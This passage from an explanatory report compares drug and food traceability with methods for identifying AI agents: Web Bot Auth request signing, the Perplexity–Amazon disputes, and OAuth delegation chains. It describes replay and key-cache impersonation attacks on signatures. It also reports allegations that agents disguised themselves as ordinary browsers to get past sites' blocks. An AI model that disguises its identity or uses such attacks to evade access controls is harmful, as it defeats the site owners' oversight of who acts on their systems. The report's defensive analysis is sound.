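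It should also be possible to detect copied identifiers. This is easier with medicines because a pharmacy dispenses each pack only once, so a second appearance of its number is suspicious. An agent may present the same identifier thousands of times a day, so the identifier can't be retired after one use. Signing each request makes copying harder, but the signatures will still pass if someone steals the key or a company shares it among several agents.

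Checks are also more effective when everyone must take part. When an EU pharmacist skips a scan, that pack goes unchecked and a forger can still use its number. The American exemption for small dispensers means that medicine can reach a patient without a final check. Most AI agents have no verifiable identifier, so a website cannot infer anything from a missing one.

Finally, somebody has to resolve mismatches. EU rules require the bodies that run the repositories to investigate every alert flagged as a possible fake, and to notify the authorities if they confirm a fake. But national procedures differ, and the Commission found that investigators could not immediately get the full record of a pack that had crossed a border. Gilead depended on Safe Chain for the document that pointed to Safe Chain's supplier, and waited six months for it. An operator whose agent fails a check may be just as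 reluctant to help, so the investigator needs the power to obtain the records from someone else.

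## Can an agent prove to a website who runs it?

Websites have had no way to check an AI agent as reliably as a pharmacist can check a medicine's serial number against the manufacturer's record. Web Bot Auth is an attempt to fill this gap by having agents sign their web requests. An IETF working group adopted it as an official draft on 1 September 2026. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains how it works. Meunier is at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, and Major is at Google. Their draft may still change, and it expires in March 2027 unless they post a new version.

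Web Bot Auth lets an agent prove that its request comes from whoever controls a particular web address. Whether that reveals the operator depends on what the website already knows about the address.

The method needs no prior arrangement between the agent and the website, because the website can look up the public key and check the signature on the agent's first visit. Giving every website a secret password for the agent would be impractical for an operator whose agent may visit thousands of sites.

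### Checking a signed request

The operator first creates a secret key, which its agent uses to sign requests, and a matching public key. It publishes the public key in a key directory, a small file at a standard location on its website. The file lists each key's ID, a hash of the key, and can include the dates between which the key is valid.

In Meunier and Major's sample request, an agent asks the website origin.example.com for a page. The operator's key directory is at signer.example.com. The agent adds three headers, which are lines of text sent with a web request.

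| Header | In the sample request | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The address signer.example.com | Shows where to find the key directory |
| Signature-Input | A list of the signed parts, the time of signing, an expiry time about three hours later, the key's ID and the label "web-bot-auth" | Shows what the signature covers and which key to check it with |
| Signature | A placeholder for a long string of characters | The signature itself |

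To make the signature, the agent puts together a short text containing the name of the website it is visiting, the address of its own key directory and the details in Signature-Input. It signs this text with the secret key.

The website reads the address in Signature-Agent, which is still unproven because the sender can write any address there. It fetches the key directory from that address over an encrypted connection and finds the key with the matching ID. It then rebuilds the short text from the request it received and uses the key to check the signature against that text. The check fails if someone has changed a signed part or the signature has expired. If the website can't reach the directory, it should treat the request as unverified rather than invalid, because the operator's server may be down.

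Websites save the keys they fetch so they don't have to look them up for every request. They must store each key with the address it came from. Otherwise, an attacker could publish a key at their own address and visit the website once so that it saved the key. The attacker could then send a request that named a well-known company's address but was signed with the attacker's key. If the website searched its saved keys by ID alone, it would find the attacker's key, see that the signature matched and attribute the request to the company. The company could not detect this, because the website would never have contacted the company's directory.

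### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at the address signed the listed parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request.

The website can recognise a visitor it has dealt with before, and can allow, limit or block requests from signer.example.com. The operator can change its keys without losing its reputation, because the address stays the same. The website can reasonably infer who the operator is if the address belongs to a company it already knows, but it learns little more than the domain's name if the address is an unfamiliar domain registered last week.

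An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and set up another. Meunier and Major did not try to prevent this in the draft, because they designed the method for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

The address also does not usually identify a single agent instance. Meunier and Major advise operators to use separate keys and directories for agents they want to distinguish, but an operator can run any number of instances behind one key.

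### Reusing a signature

The sample signature covers the website's name but not the page the agent requested. Anyone who sees the request, such as a proxy that decrypts traffic for the website, can therefore copy the three headers onto a different request to the same website, which is called a replay. The copied signature would pass the check for any page until it expired, even if the agent had only asked to read something and the new request submitted a form. It would fail on another website because the name would be wrong.

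Operators can limit replays by signing more of the request, including the page's path and whether the agent is reading or submitting. They can also set a short expiry time, which Meunier and Major recommend keeping to 24 hours or less. For more protection, a website can ask the agent to include in the signature a number that the website will accept only once. All the website's servers then have to share a record of used numbers, and the draft lets each website decide whether this is worth the trouble.

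Agents normally don't sign the body of a request, which holds the contents of a form or an order. Most automated requests only ask for a page and have no body. To sign a body, an agent would have to compute a hash of all of it before sending any, which would slow large uploads. An agent can still choose to include and sign such a hash.

This omission matters more for an agent that buys things than for one that reads pages. In the flight booking that went wrong, the fare class would probably have been in the body of the request. A standard Web Bot Auth signature could have shown that the traveller's agent contacted the booking agency, but not whether it asked for economy or business class. To settle that, the agent would also have had to sign a hash of the order, and the agency would have had to keep the order.

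A signature can pass through an intermediary intact if the intermediary does not change the signed parts. The intermediary can also add its own signature. In one of Meunier and Major's examples, Alice's agent fetches a page through a remote browser, which runs on another company's servers. The agent signs its request, and the remote browser signs both its own details and the agent's signature. The website can verify that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but it would need a separate record of delegation to tell whether Alice's agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

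### How many agents identify themselves?

Few of the best-known agents identified themselves reliably at the end of 2025. Only one of the 30 in the 2025 AI Agent Index signed its requests. The index counts products, so it doesn't show what share of agents' requests were signed, since a single popular agent could account for much of the traffic.

Signing has spread a little since then. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, reports that some agents running in cloud browsers now sign their traffic. Software for signing requests or checking signatures is available in several programming languages, and a website can leave the checking to a company that filters its traffic.

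Figures for "AI traffic" can be a misleading guide to how many agents websites need to identify. Visits to US shops from links in generative AI services were 4,700% higher in July 2025 than a year earlier. But there were very few such visits to begin with, and Loosemore points out that most came from people using AI to research their shopping, not from agents buying things.

### Agents in the user's own browser

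Some agents run in the user's own browser and use accounts the user is already logged in to. The website may then receive the same cookies, account details and device signals as if the user were clicking. Software that looks for bots may detect unusual behaviour, but it cannot reliably determine whether the user asked an agent to act. Loosemore therefore advises organisations to treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a person is at the keyboard.

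Signing requests securely is also harder for these agents. If every copy of a browser contained the same secret key, any user could try to extract it and sign requests in the operator's name. Giving each copy its own key would make theft less damaging, but websites could use the key to track an individual across sites. For this reason, Meunier and Major warn against tying keys to particular people. The operator could keep the key on its own servers and sign each request there, but it would then have to be involved in every request the agent made.

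Loosemore instead proposes limiting what any logged-in visitor can do, whether or not an agent is involved. A service could cap spending, ask the user for fresh confirmation before an unusual or irreversible action, issue a receipt and offer a way to undo the result. These measures reduce the harm an unidentified agent can do, but they don't reveal who runs it.

### The disputes with Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, has been in two disputes over whether its software should identify itself. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused it of disguising some of its requests as ordinary Chrome traffic to reach pages whose owners had blocked its crawlers. Perplexity replied that it fetched pages in response to users' questions, and that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from Browserbase, a company that rents out cloud browsers, for Perplexity's. If Perplexity and Browserbase had signed their requests,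 their traffic would have been much easier to tell apart.

The second dispute is over Comet, a browser that Perplexity released in 2025. Comet runs on the user's computer and has an optional AI assistant. When a user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. It wanted the assistant to identify itself in its browser name, which would have let Amazon block it, but Perplexity chose not to. Amazon sued on 4 November 2025. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleged that Comet disguised itself as Google Chrome and that Perplexity had broken federal and Californian laws against unauthorised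 access to computers. In the complaint, quoted in JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It’s a Victim of AI Lockpicking*, Amazon compared this to a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick".

Perplexity's main reply was that Comet's users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's servers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to FindLaw, Perplexity also argued that Amazon was more worried about shoppers seeing fewer advertisements than about security, which Amazon disputed.

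The case depended on who was acting when the assistant clicked a button. Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details without making Apple the shopper. Amazon replied that Safari does not decide what to do next, whereas Perplexity's servers directed the assistant as it moved around the store. A district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, although it had indicated that the decision was close.

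The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote that the federal law concerns access by a person and the assistant is a tool. Perplexity's servers sent instructions to the user's computer but never communicated directly with Amazon's servers, so the user, not Perplexity, accessed the store. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access.

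The ruling covered only what "access" means in laws against hacking. The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds for the assistant's actions, or whether the answer would change if a company had more control over its agent. It noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

The ruling shows why identifying the user does not fully attribute an agent's action. Amazon's record of a purchase would point to the customer's account, and the court found that it was the customer who accessed the store. But the customer may not know which pages the assistant opened, and the instructions came from Perplexity's servers. If the assistant bought the wrong item, an investigator would also need Perplexity's records to find out why.

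Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in which it relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon alleges that Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the judges (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

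Amazon had started blocking another agent, Meta's Muse, the evening before. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse could not see people's passwords. The block shows that a website can sometimes recognise an agent that does not identify itself.

Amazon argues that businesses should be able to decide whether to deal with agents, just as restaurants can decide whether to deal with a food delivery app. Perplexity argues that users have a right to shop through an agent. Amazon sells its own AI agents, so it has both commercial and security interests in the outcome. Whichever company is right, a reliable signature would make an agent easier to block, so operators who expect a website to turn them away have a reason not to sign.

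### Linking an agent to a legal entity

Some proposals would link an agent to a registered organisation rather than only to a web address. The legal entity identifier, or LEI, is a 20-character code that identifies companies and other organisations, mainly in financial transactions. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the system.

GLEIF's verifiable LEI, or vLEI, turns the code into a digitally signed credential. GLEIF authorises issuers, which check an organisation before giving it a credential. The organisation can then issue credentials to people who act for it in particular roles. GLEIF now proposes using the vLEI for AI agents that make payments. This is meant to let the recipient check who sent an agent, what it can do and for how long (McConvey, 2026, *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*).

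This would answer the website's question more directly than Web Bot Auth. A website could follow the signatures from the agent to the organisation, and from the organisation to GLEIF. An operator that wanted to escape its reputation would need another organisation with an LEI, which is harder to get than a new web address. An operator could still hide behind a shell company, though. A private individual would not normally have an LEI, so their agent would probably have to rely on its supplier's credential, which would not identify the individual.

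Decentralised identifiers, or DIDs, are designed to work without a central registrar. An agent's owner creates one from a public key and records it in a shared registry, often a blockchain, where others can look up the key. Ramil and colleagues argue that central registration suits agents poorly because people can copy and retire them at machine speed, across platforms that don't trust one another.

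Linking a DID to a person or company requires a signed credential from an issuer that the website trusts. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register any number of valid DIDs, so their proposal adds a time-limited authorisation from a human owner, a hash of the agent's model and behavioural checks to detect a swapped model. With either DIDs or the vLEI, the link to a legal person is only as reliable as the issuer's checks.

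### Comparing signatures with serial numbers

Web Bot Auth's key directory is a live record of the keys an operator currently accepts as its own. The operator maintains this record itself, and nobody else has to confirm who the operator is. Counterfeiters, by contrast, could not edit the records that exposed fake medicines. An issuer of vLEIs would provide a more independent check of the operator's identity.

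A stolen key can also keep working after the operator removes it from the directory. The draft has no way to notify websites of a theft, so an operator can only remove the key and wait for them to fetch a new copy of the directory. The sample directory allows websites to keep a copy for a day, so an attacker could go on signing requests for up to a day after the key was removed.

Copying is harder to detect with agents than with medicines, because an operator may legitimately run thousands of instances with one key. A website could detect a replayed request by requiring a single-use number in each one, but this would not expose a thief who has the secret key and can sign new requests.

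Participation is voluntary, and making it compulsory would be much harder than with medicines. Regulators can require a serial number on every pack of a prescription medicine because licensed firms make all the genuine ones. Websites also have human visitors, who don't sign their requests and would be shut out if websites rejected everything unsigned. But if a website accepted unsigned requests, any agent that could pass for a person could get in. To prevent that, websites would have to ask people to prove that they are human, which would reduce their privacy somewhat.

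Nobody is required to investigate when an agent's signature fails, whereas the bodies that run the EU's medicine repositories must investigate alerts. Web Bot Auth lets each website decide how to respond, and gives it no way to warn other websites about an agent. A website can block the sender's address but has no right to demand the operator's records.

The comparison with medicines also fails because software is cheap to copy and change. Counterfeiters have to make and ship every fake pack, whereas an operator can launch thousands of agents under new addresses at very little cost. A sealed pack should also reach the pharmacy with the same tablets inside, but an operator can change an agent's model, instructions and tools between requests without affecting the signature.

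## Why do investigators lose the source of contaminated food?

Unlike tablets in a sealed pack, food from different farms usually gets mixed. Processors shred lettuce from several farms into one bag, millers grind wheat from a hundred farms into one batch of flour, and repackers sort tomatoes from different growers into boxes by size and ripeness. An investigator can then use the number on a farm's crate only if somebody recorded which crates went into which bags.

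### One step back, one step forward

Since the mid-2000s, American and European law has required most food businesses to record whom they bought a food from and whom they sold it to. Regulators call this "one step back, one step forward". No firm has to know the whole route, so investigators start at the shop or restaurant, ask who supplied the food, then ask that supplier the same question, and so on until they reach a farm.

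*The Food and Drug Administration's Food Traceability Rule* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives an example of such a traceback. People fall ill after eating food from two restaurants and a grocery store, which together have 15 direct and indirect suppliers. One restaurant's records lead to two distributors. The first bought from Grower/Packer C. The second bought from a repacker, which bought from a packer, which bought from Grower D. At this point either grower could be the source. Investigators then follow the records of the other restaurant and the store, and find that only Grower/Packer C is in all three supply chains.

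This works as long as each firm can match what it sold to what it bought, which becomes difficult once a firm mixes its supplies. Suppose a repacker buys tomatoes from three farms on Monday and sells boxes to twenty restaurants on Tuesday. Its records can satisfy the one-step rule by naming all the farms and restaurants, yet not show which farm's tomatoes went to which restaurant. If a distributor buys from four such repackers, each supplied by three different farms, and doesn't record which repacker's boxes go to which restaurant, the tomatoes in one meal could have come from any of twelve farms.

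### Tracing 40 products back to the farm

The inspector general of the US health department, which includes FDA, tested the one-step records by trying to trace food back to its source (HHS Office of Inspector General, *Traceability in the Food Supply Chain*, 2009). Staff bought ten kinds of food, including eggs, flour, tomatoes and bottled water, in each of four metropolitan areas. They asked each shop who had supplied the item, then asked the supplier the same question, and so on until they reached a farm, the US border or a firm that could not name its source. They contacted 220 businesses in all.

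A product counted as traced only if every firm could give information specific to that item or its lot (production batch) and no more than ten farms had contributed to the lot.

| Result | Products | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Traced through every stage | 5 | Three cartons of eggs, a yogurt, a bottle of water |
| Only the firms that probably handled it identified | 31 | A bag of flour |
| Not even the probable firms identified | 4 | A tomato, a bag of ice, a bottle of fruit juice, a bottle of water |

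The eggs were easy to trace because each carton had gone straight from a farm to a shop. The yogurt could be traced too, although it came from four farms and had passed through four facilities, so a longer route is traceable if everyone on it keeps track of lots. However, 30 of the 44 distributors, wholesalers and warehouses that the inspectors interviewed kept no lot information, and none of the 21 retailers kept any. The law required only manufacturers, processors and packers to record lot numbers, and only if the numbers existed, so one ice maker that had none was still complying.

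Mixing food from different farms made tracing harder. Of the 37 facilities that bought directly from farms, 15 combined produce from more than ten farms, and almost half of those 15 combined produce from 100 or more. For the bag of flour, a storage firm could only list every farm that had delivered wheat in the previous harvest season. The manager of one grain store estimated that contamination from a single farm would put millions of bags at risk, so losing track of the source also makes a recall far larger than necessary.

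Many firms could not meet even the basic record-keeping requirement. Of the 118 facilities that had to keep records, 70 failed to supply all the contact details the law required, and a quarter of the managers who answered the question had not heard of the rules. FDA could have found some of these gaps earlier, but it was allowed to demand records only once it reasonably believed a food was dangerous.

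Forty products are too few to represent the whole food supply, as the inspector general acknowledged, and the interviews date from 2007. The exercise is still a good guide to where recordkeeping fails, because staff traced real products instead of relying on firms' descriptions of their own systems.

### Tomatoes first, then peppers

In spring 2008, people across the United States began falling ill with an uncommon type of Salmonella called Saintpaul. Investigators asked patients what they had eaten, and raw tomatoes stood out. On 7 June, the FDA warned people nationwide not to eat several kinds of raw red tomato. Shops and restaurants withdrew them, and the industry estimated that growers lost more than $100 million.

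The tomato records did not lead to one farm or packer. This should have counted against the theory that tomatoes were the source, but repackers mix tomatoes so thoroughly that poor records could also have explained it. People also kept falling ill after tomatoes had disappeared from menus. When investigators looked at groups of patients who had eaten at the same restaurants, they began to suspect jalapeño peppers, which people often eat with tomatoes in salsa and are less likely to remember.

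The FDA lifted the tomato warning on 17 July. Four days later it announced that it had found the outbreak strain on a jalapeño at a distributor in Texas, and it later found it at a farm in Mexico. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, counted more than 1,400 cases and never entirely ruled out tomatoes as a cause of some early ones. But the warning had cost tomato growers a large part of their season and, for about a month, had drawn public attention away from the peppers.

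### Horsemeat with the right names on the invoices

In January 2013 Ireland's food safety authority announced that it had found horse DNA in burgers sold as beef. The following month, tests showed that the meat in some Findus frozen beef lasagne was up to 100% horse.

The lasagne came from a factory in Luxembourg owned by the French company Comigel. Comigel had bought the meat from Spanghero, another French company. Spanghero had bought it from Draap, a firm registered in Cyprus and run by a Dutch trader. Draap had bought it from slaughterhouses in Romania, which had sold it as horse. French investigators concluded that Spanghero had relabelled it as beef, and in 2019 a Paris court convicted the trader and a former Spanghero director.

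One-step records helped the authorities follow these sales across several countries. The records had not exposed the fraud, because the rule requires a firm to name its supplier and customer, and an invoice can name both correctly and still describe the meat falsely. A DNA test, which did not depend on paperwork, showed that something was wrong.

### Cinnamon from outside the regulator's reach

In autumn 2023, health officials in North Carolina found that four children with high levels of lead in their blood had all eaten WanaBana apple cinnamon purée, which came in pouches from a factory in Ecuador. The CDC eventually counted more than 500 confirmed, probable or suspected cases across the United States.

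FDA inspectors tested cinnamon at the factory and found up to 5,110 parts per million of lead, about 2,000 times the limit that international standard-setters were considering for such spices. The factory had bought the cinnamon from an Ecuadorian supplier, which had it ground at a local mill. Tests on unground sticks, imported from Sri Lanka, found no lead. By February 2024 Ecuador's regulator had named the mill's operator as the likely source.

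Investigators traced the contamination to a particular mill within a few months, a better result than for most of the inspector general's 40 products. But FDA could not act against the mill or the supplier, because neither shipped food directly to the United States. It could stop the pouches at the border, but it had to leave the rest to Ecuador.

### What the traceability rule adds

Congress ordered better records in section 204 of the Food Safety Modernization Act, which became law in 2011, and the FDA issued the resulting Food Traceability Rule in November 2022. The rule covers a list of higher-risk foods, including leafy greens, tomatoes, fresh peppers, shell eggs, nut butters and some cheeses and seafood.

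FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* requires firms to keep records at seven kinds of "critical tracking event": harvesting, cooling before packing, initial packing, the first receipt on land of food from a fishing vessel, shipping, receiving and transformation. Transformation includes processing, repacking, relabelling and mixing. At each event the firm must record "key data elements", such as the date, the location and the supplier.

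The traceability lot code links these records. Suppose two farms pack lettuce and label their lots A and B. Every firm that ships or receives a lot must record its code and may not replace it. A processor then shreds A and B together. Because this is a transformation, the processor assigns a new code, C, and keeps a record that connects C to A and B. When the bags arrive, the restaurant records C and a reference to the firm that assigned it. If customers fall ill, investigators can go from the restaurant to the processor without working through each distributor, and from there to two farms instead of everyone who supplied lettuce that month.

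When FDA asks for records, a firm has 24 hours to produce them, unless FDA agrees to a longer period. The 2005 rules also set a 24-hour limit. Under a new requirement, most firms must send FDA a sortable spreadsheet during an outbreak, so that investigators can compare firms' records without retyping invoices.

Food tracking under the rule is less precise than medicine tracking. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress barred FDA from requiring firms to track individual cases of food, let alone single packages. Congress also left some mixed raw commodities under the old one-step rule, although mixing was one reason the inspector general's staff could not trace products to a farm. Of the three incidents above, the rule would have helped most with the peppers. Cinnamon is not on the list, and a lot code would not have exposed the horsemeat, since a fraudster can attach a valid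 code to the wrong meat.

### The lettuce outbreak of 2026

A summer 2026 outbreak of Cyclospora, a parasite that causes prolonged diarrhoea, showed how far investigators can get without the rule, which was not yet in force. By 13 July, more than 400 people in four states had fallen ill, according to CDC's *Investigation Update* (2026). Many had eaten at Taco Bell, a restaurant chain. Michigan officials analysed the meals of 190 patients, 90% of whom reported eating iceberg lettuce.

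Taco Bell restaurants in the affected states used different lettuce suppliers, so investigators had something to compare. On 16 July FDA announced that records from restaurants where patients had eaten pointed to one supplier, and the next day it named Taylor Farms de Mexico. The company recalled all its iceberg lettuce from central Mexico.

On 18 July, FDA mistakenly reported that a sample of the company's lettuce had tested positive for the parasite. Its laboratory staff re-examined the result, and on 19 July FDA withdrew it as a false positive. FDA's *Investigation of Multistate Outbreak of Cyclospora Illnesses* (2026) explains that the recall rested on the interviews and the traceback, so the error did not change the basis for it. Genetic tests on samples from patients later supported the view that their infections had a common source.

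CDC's final count was 12,883 illnesses, 570 hospitalisations and two deaths. In October, FDA reported finding the parasite in a wastewater tank at the processing plant and in a drainage ditch at one of the farms that grew the lettuce (Beach, 2026, *FDA found Cyclospora at Taylor Farms lettuce operation*). FDA still could not establish how the lettuce became contaminated.

Marler (2026), a lawyer who represents many of the patients, blames poor records for much of the delay in *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11*. He argues that the records between packer and restaurant probably lacked a matching lot code. The first illnesses began on 14 June, more than a month before the recall, and at the peak over 1,000 people were infected in a single day, so even a few days mattered. But officials can take up to six weeks to connect a patient to a Cyclospora outbreak, and FDA's updates do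 not say when the traceback began. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the delay came from poor records and how much from slow diagnosis.

### Why firms have until July 2028

Firms originally had to comply by 20 January 2026. In March 2025 FDA announced that it wanted to give them another 30 months, and in August it formally proposed 20 July 2028. In November 2025 Congress barred FDA from spending money to enforce the rule before that date.

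The industry argues that a firm cannot record a code its supplier never sent. FDA accepted this when it proposed the delay, saying that even the few firms that were nearly ready depended on accurate data from others that might not be ready. At industry meetings in 2024, some participants reported that small suppliers, foreign suppliers and independent restaurants knew little about the rule. Two grocery trade associations backed the delay and complained that the requirements were complex, according to The Food Institute's *FDA Delays Food Traceability Rule, Industry Rejoices*.

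Safety groups reply that the industry has known the traceability rule was coming since Congress passed the Act. Brian Ronholm of Consumer Reports, quoted by Tri-State Livestock News, blamed a small part of the industry for seeking a delay "despite having 15 years to prepare". He also feared that the delay would undercut retailers that had told their suppliers to comply early. In August 2026, while the lettuce outbreak was still going on, the Safe Food Coalition sent Congress a letter asking it to end the delay (Beach, 2026, *Coalition wants Congress to rescind delay of food traceability rule*).

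The industry is right that firms depend on one another, but that is also a reason to set a fixed deadline, since a firm gains little by preparing before its suppliers do. FDA was not ready either, because the system it is building to analyse firms' data was unfinished in January 2026. The agency now expects to complete it by July 2028.

A change to the lot-code requirement could matter more than the date. The November 2025 law required FDA to consider more flexible ways of meeting it, and a House committee asked for four trials of tracebacks in which restaurants, shops and warehouses do not record lot codes. Restaurants and shops make up about nine in ten of the establishments the rule covers, so exempting them would save a great deal of work, but it would also preserve the gap that the inspector general found at all 21 retailers. Marler argues that firms would still do the paperwork but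 without the lot code, which is the part that makes a trace faster. Trials could test this if they include foods that several firms have mixed.

FDA has since issued draft guidance that would reduce some firms' duties, according to *FDA meeting seeks to gather input on exemptions from Food Traceability Rule* (Beach, 2026). The agency held a second public meeting on lot tracking on 6 November 2026 and is taking written comments until 6 December. The temporary law that funds the government expires on 11 December, and Congress must decide whether its replacement will repeat the restrictions on the rule.

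### Tests for handovers and mixing

These cases suggest four tests for any record that passes between organisations, including the record of authority when one AI agent delegates to another.

Investigators can lose the source of contaminated food when records don't link inputs to outputs at every transformation. Complete lists of suppliers and customers are not enough. A firm that mixes flour has to record which inputs went into each batch at the time, because nobody can work that out from the finished flour. Somebody also needs an independent way to check what went in. Otherwise, even a carefully kept record may connect a false label to a real supplier.

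Firms must also be able to read each other's records. The Institute of Food Technologists ran trial tracebacks for the FDA in 2011 and 2012 and found that many firms' existing systems could support some tracing. The difficulties came from poor communication, different terms for the same thing and the lack of a standard set of records.

The speed of a trace depends on how many firms investigators must ask in turn and how quickly each one replies. If five firms each take the full 24 hours, and each has to name the next, the trace takes five days. A code that identifies the firm where the lot began can cut out most of those requests. Investigators also need legal power over the firm they find, or a foreign regulator willing to use its own.

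Finally, investigators need a way to correct a wrong answer. FDA withdrew the false lettuce result after a day, and the recall could stand because it rested on separate evidence. The tomato warning lasted almost six weeks, partly because investigators could not tell whether the records failed to lead to a common source because they were badly kept or because investigators were tracing the wrong food. A trace should therefore show where a link is missing and which other sources remain possible, so investigators do not mistake a gap in the records for evidence against whoever they already suspect.

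## Does authority stay traceable when agents delegate to other agents?

When one AI agent asks another to do part of a job, it passes on some of the authority its user gave it. The traveller in the flight example authorised only an assistant, but the agency's agent and the airline's agent also acted before the ticket was issued. An investigator needs a record of each handover to trace the ticket back to the traveller's instructions.

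Most efforts to keep such a record build on OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app access to, say, their calendar without revealing their password. An authorization server issues the app an access token, a piece of data that the app presents with each request to show what it is allowed to do. The server usually signs the token so that any change can be detected.

### What each access token contains

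*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes how a program can trade a token it has received for one that suits the next service. Suppose the assistant, the agency and the airline all rely on the same authorization server. The assistant presents its token to the agency. The agency's agent sends the server this token and another that identifies the agent, and gets back a token for the airline. The airline's agent repeats the exchange to reach the ticketing system.

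| Token presented to | On behalf of | Current actor | Earlier actors, latest first | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Traveller | Assistant | None | Search, hold, book |
| Airline | Traveller | Agency's agent | Assistant | Hold, book |
| Ticketing system | Traveller | Airline's agent | Agency's agent, assistant | Book |

The main part of the airline's token would look like this:

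```
{
  "sub": "traveller",
  "aud": "airline",
  "scope": "hold book",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agency-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

The top-level "sub" field identifies the traveller, "aud" identifies the service that should accept the token, and "scope" lists the permitted actions. The outer "act" claim identifies the agent now acting, and the "act" claim nested inside it identifies the previous agent. The token doesn't show that the traveller wanted a cheap seat unless the companies have agreed on a scope for fare classes.

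### How far can the airline rely on the earlier names?

Under the standard, the airline may consider only the token's main fields and the current actor when it decides whether to accept the booking. Jones and colleagues describe earlier actors, who are named in nested claims, as "informational only", so an airline that distrusted the traveller's assistant could not refuse the order just because the assistant appeared in one of those claims.

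An investigator can still read the history afterwards, but the agents did not sign it, so it shows only what the authorization server recorded. *OAuth Actor Receipts*, a proposal from April 2026, points out that the reader has to trust that the latest issuer preserved the chain accurately.

Token exchange also allows impersonation, in which the server issues a token with no chain. The token names only the traveller, so the airline cannot tell the agent from the person. This is the only possible result if the agent sends the server the traveller's token without also sending its own.

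Cancelling the original permission may not stop the later agents. If the traveller withdraws the assistant's authority, the airline's token stays valid until it expires, unless the companies have built a way to pass on the cancellation. Short token lifetimes limit the damage. The tokens in Jones and colleagues' examples last between a minute and an hour.

### Transaction tokens and workload identity

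A transaction token fixes the details of one order as the order passes through a single company's systems. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) gives the example of an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares. When an order arrives, the company's gateway requests a signed token that records a transaction number, the customer, the purpose and the details that must not change. Each internal system checks the token and passes it on unaltered.

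For the flight, those details could include one economy seat and a maximum price. If the airline's gateway recorded "economy" and the ticketing system issued business class, an investigator would know the error happened inside the airline. But the token wouldn't show what the traveller had told the agency, and nobody outside the airline's systems should accept it. The token also identifies only the program that requested it, so the other programs must log the transaction number to show that they handled the order.

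*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes replacing the token each time a different agent takes over. The new token would contain updated information about the agent but still identify the original user and actor.

Another IETF group, Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), works on how software proves its identity to other software. A workload is software running for a particular purpose. It may consist of several running instances (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026, *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture*). The agency's workload identity might therefore cover its whole booking service rather than the instance that handled this traveller.

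*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches, using WIMSE to identify the agent and OAuth to carry its authority. The WIMSE group had adopted the draft by September 2026.

### Having each agent sign its own step

An investigator would have better evidence if each agent signed a statement of its own part. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "declared" chains, in which the authorization server lists the actors, from "verified" chains, in which the actors also sign.

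In a verified chain, the assistant signs a statement that identifies the assistant and the agency it is about to contact. The server puts a hash of this statement in the token. The agency's agent then signs its own statement, which lists both agents in order, identifies the airline as the next recipient, and includes a hash that covers the earlier step. If someone later removed the assistant from the list, the hashes would no longer match.

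Somebody has to keep the signed statements, because the token contains only the hash and an investigator cannot reconstruct a lost statement from it. The airline doesn't join the chain until its agent contacts another system, although the airline can sign an acknowledgement that it accepted the request. Even a complete chain doesn't establish that the order was correct.

Companies may also not want to reveal every supplier or customer in the chain. Prasad and colleagues let the server show the recipient the whole chain, part of it or only the current actor. If the server hides some actors, an investigator may later need its records to identify them.

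Several groups have proposed ways to record delegation. An IETF draft from July 2026 has each agent sign its own step, which depends on the recipient already having a trusted way to get the agents' keys. Participants at a June meeting of the OAuth working group counted seven drafts on delegation and asked whether to combine them or whether it was "way too early", according to the minutes (IETF, 2026).

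### Why a stranger cannot check that authority has narrowed

An agent should pass on no more authority than it received. Suppose the traveller lets the assistant spend up to £300. The assistant could give the agency's agent a limit of £280, and that agent could give the airline's agent a limit of £250. If the agency's agent passed on a limit of £900, it would be granting authority it did not have.

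An authorization server that has a record of the £280 limit can refuse to issue the £900 token. But if the agency runs its own server and issues the token anyway, the airline sees only a valid signature and a limit of £900. To detect the change, the airline would need the earlier grants and a reliable way to check who signed them. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, observes that narrowing a token's permissions often depends on the issuer's policy, which outsiders cannot verify from the token.

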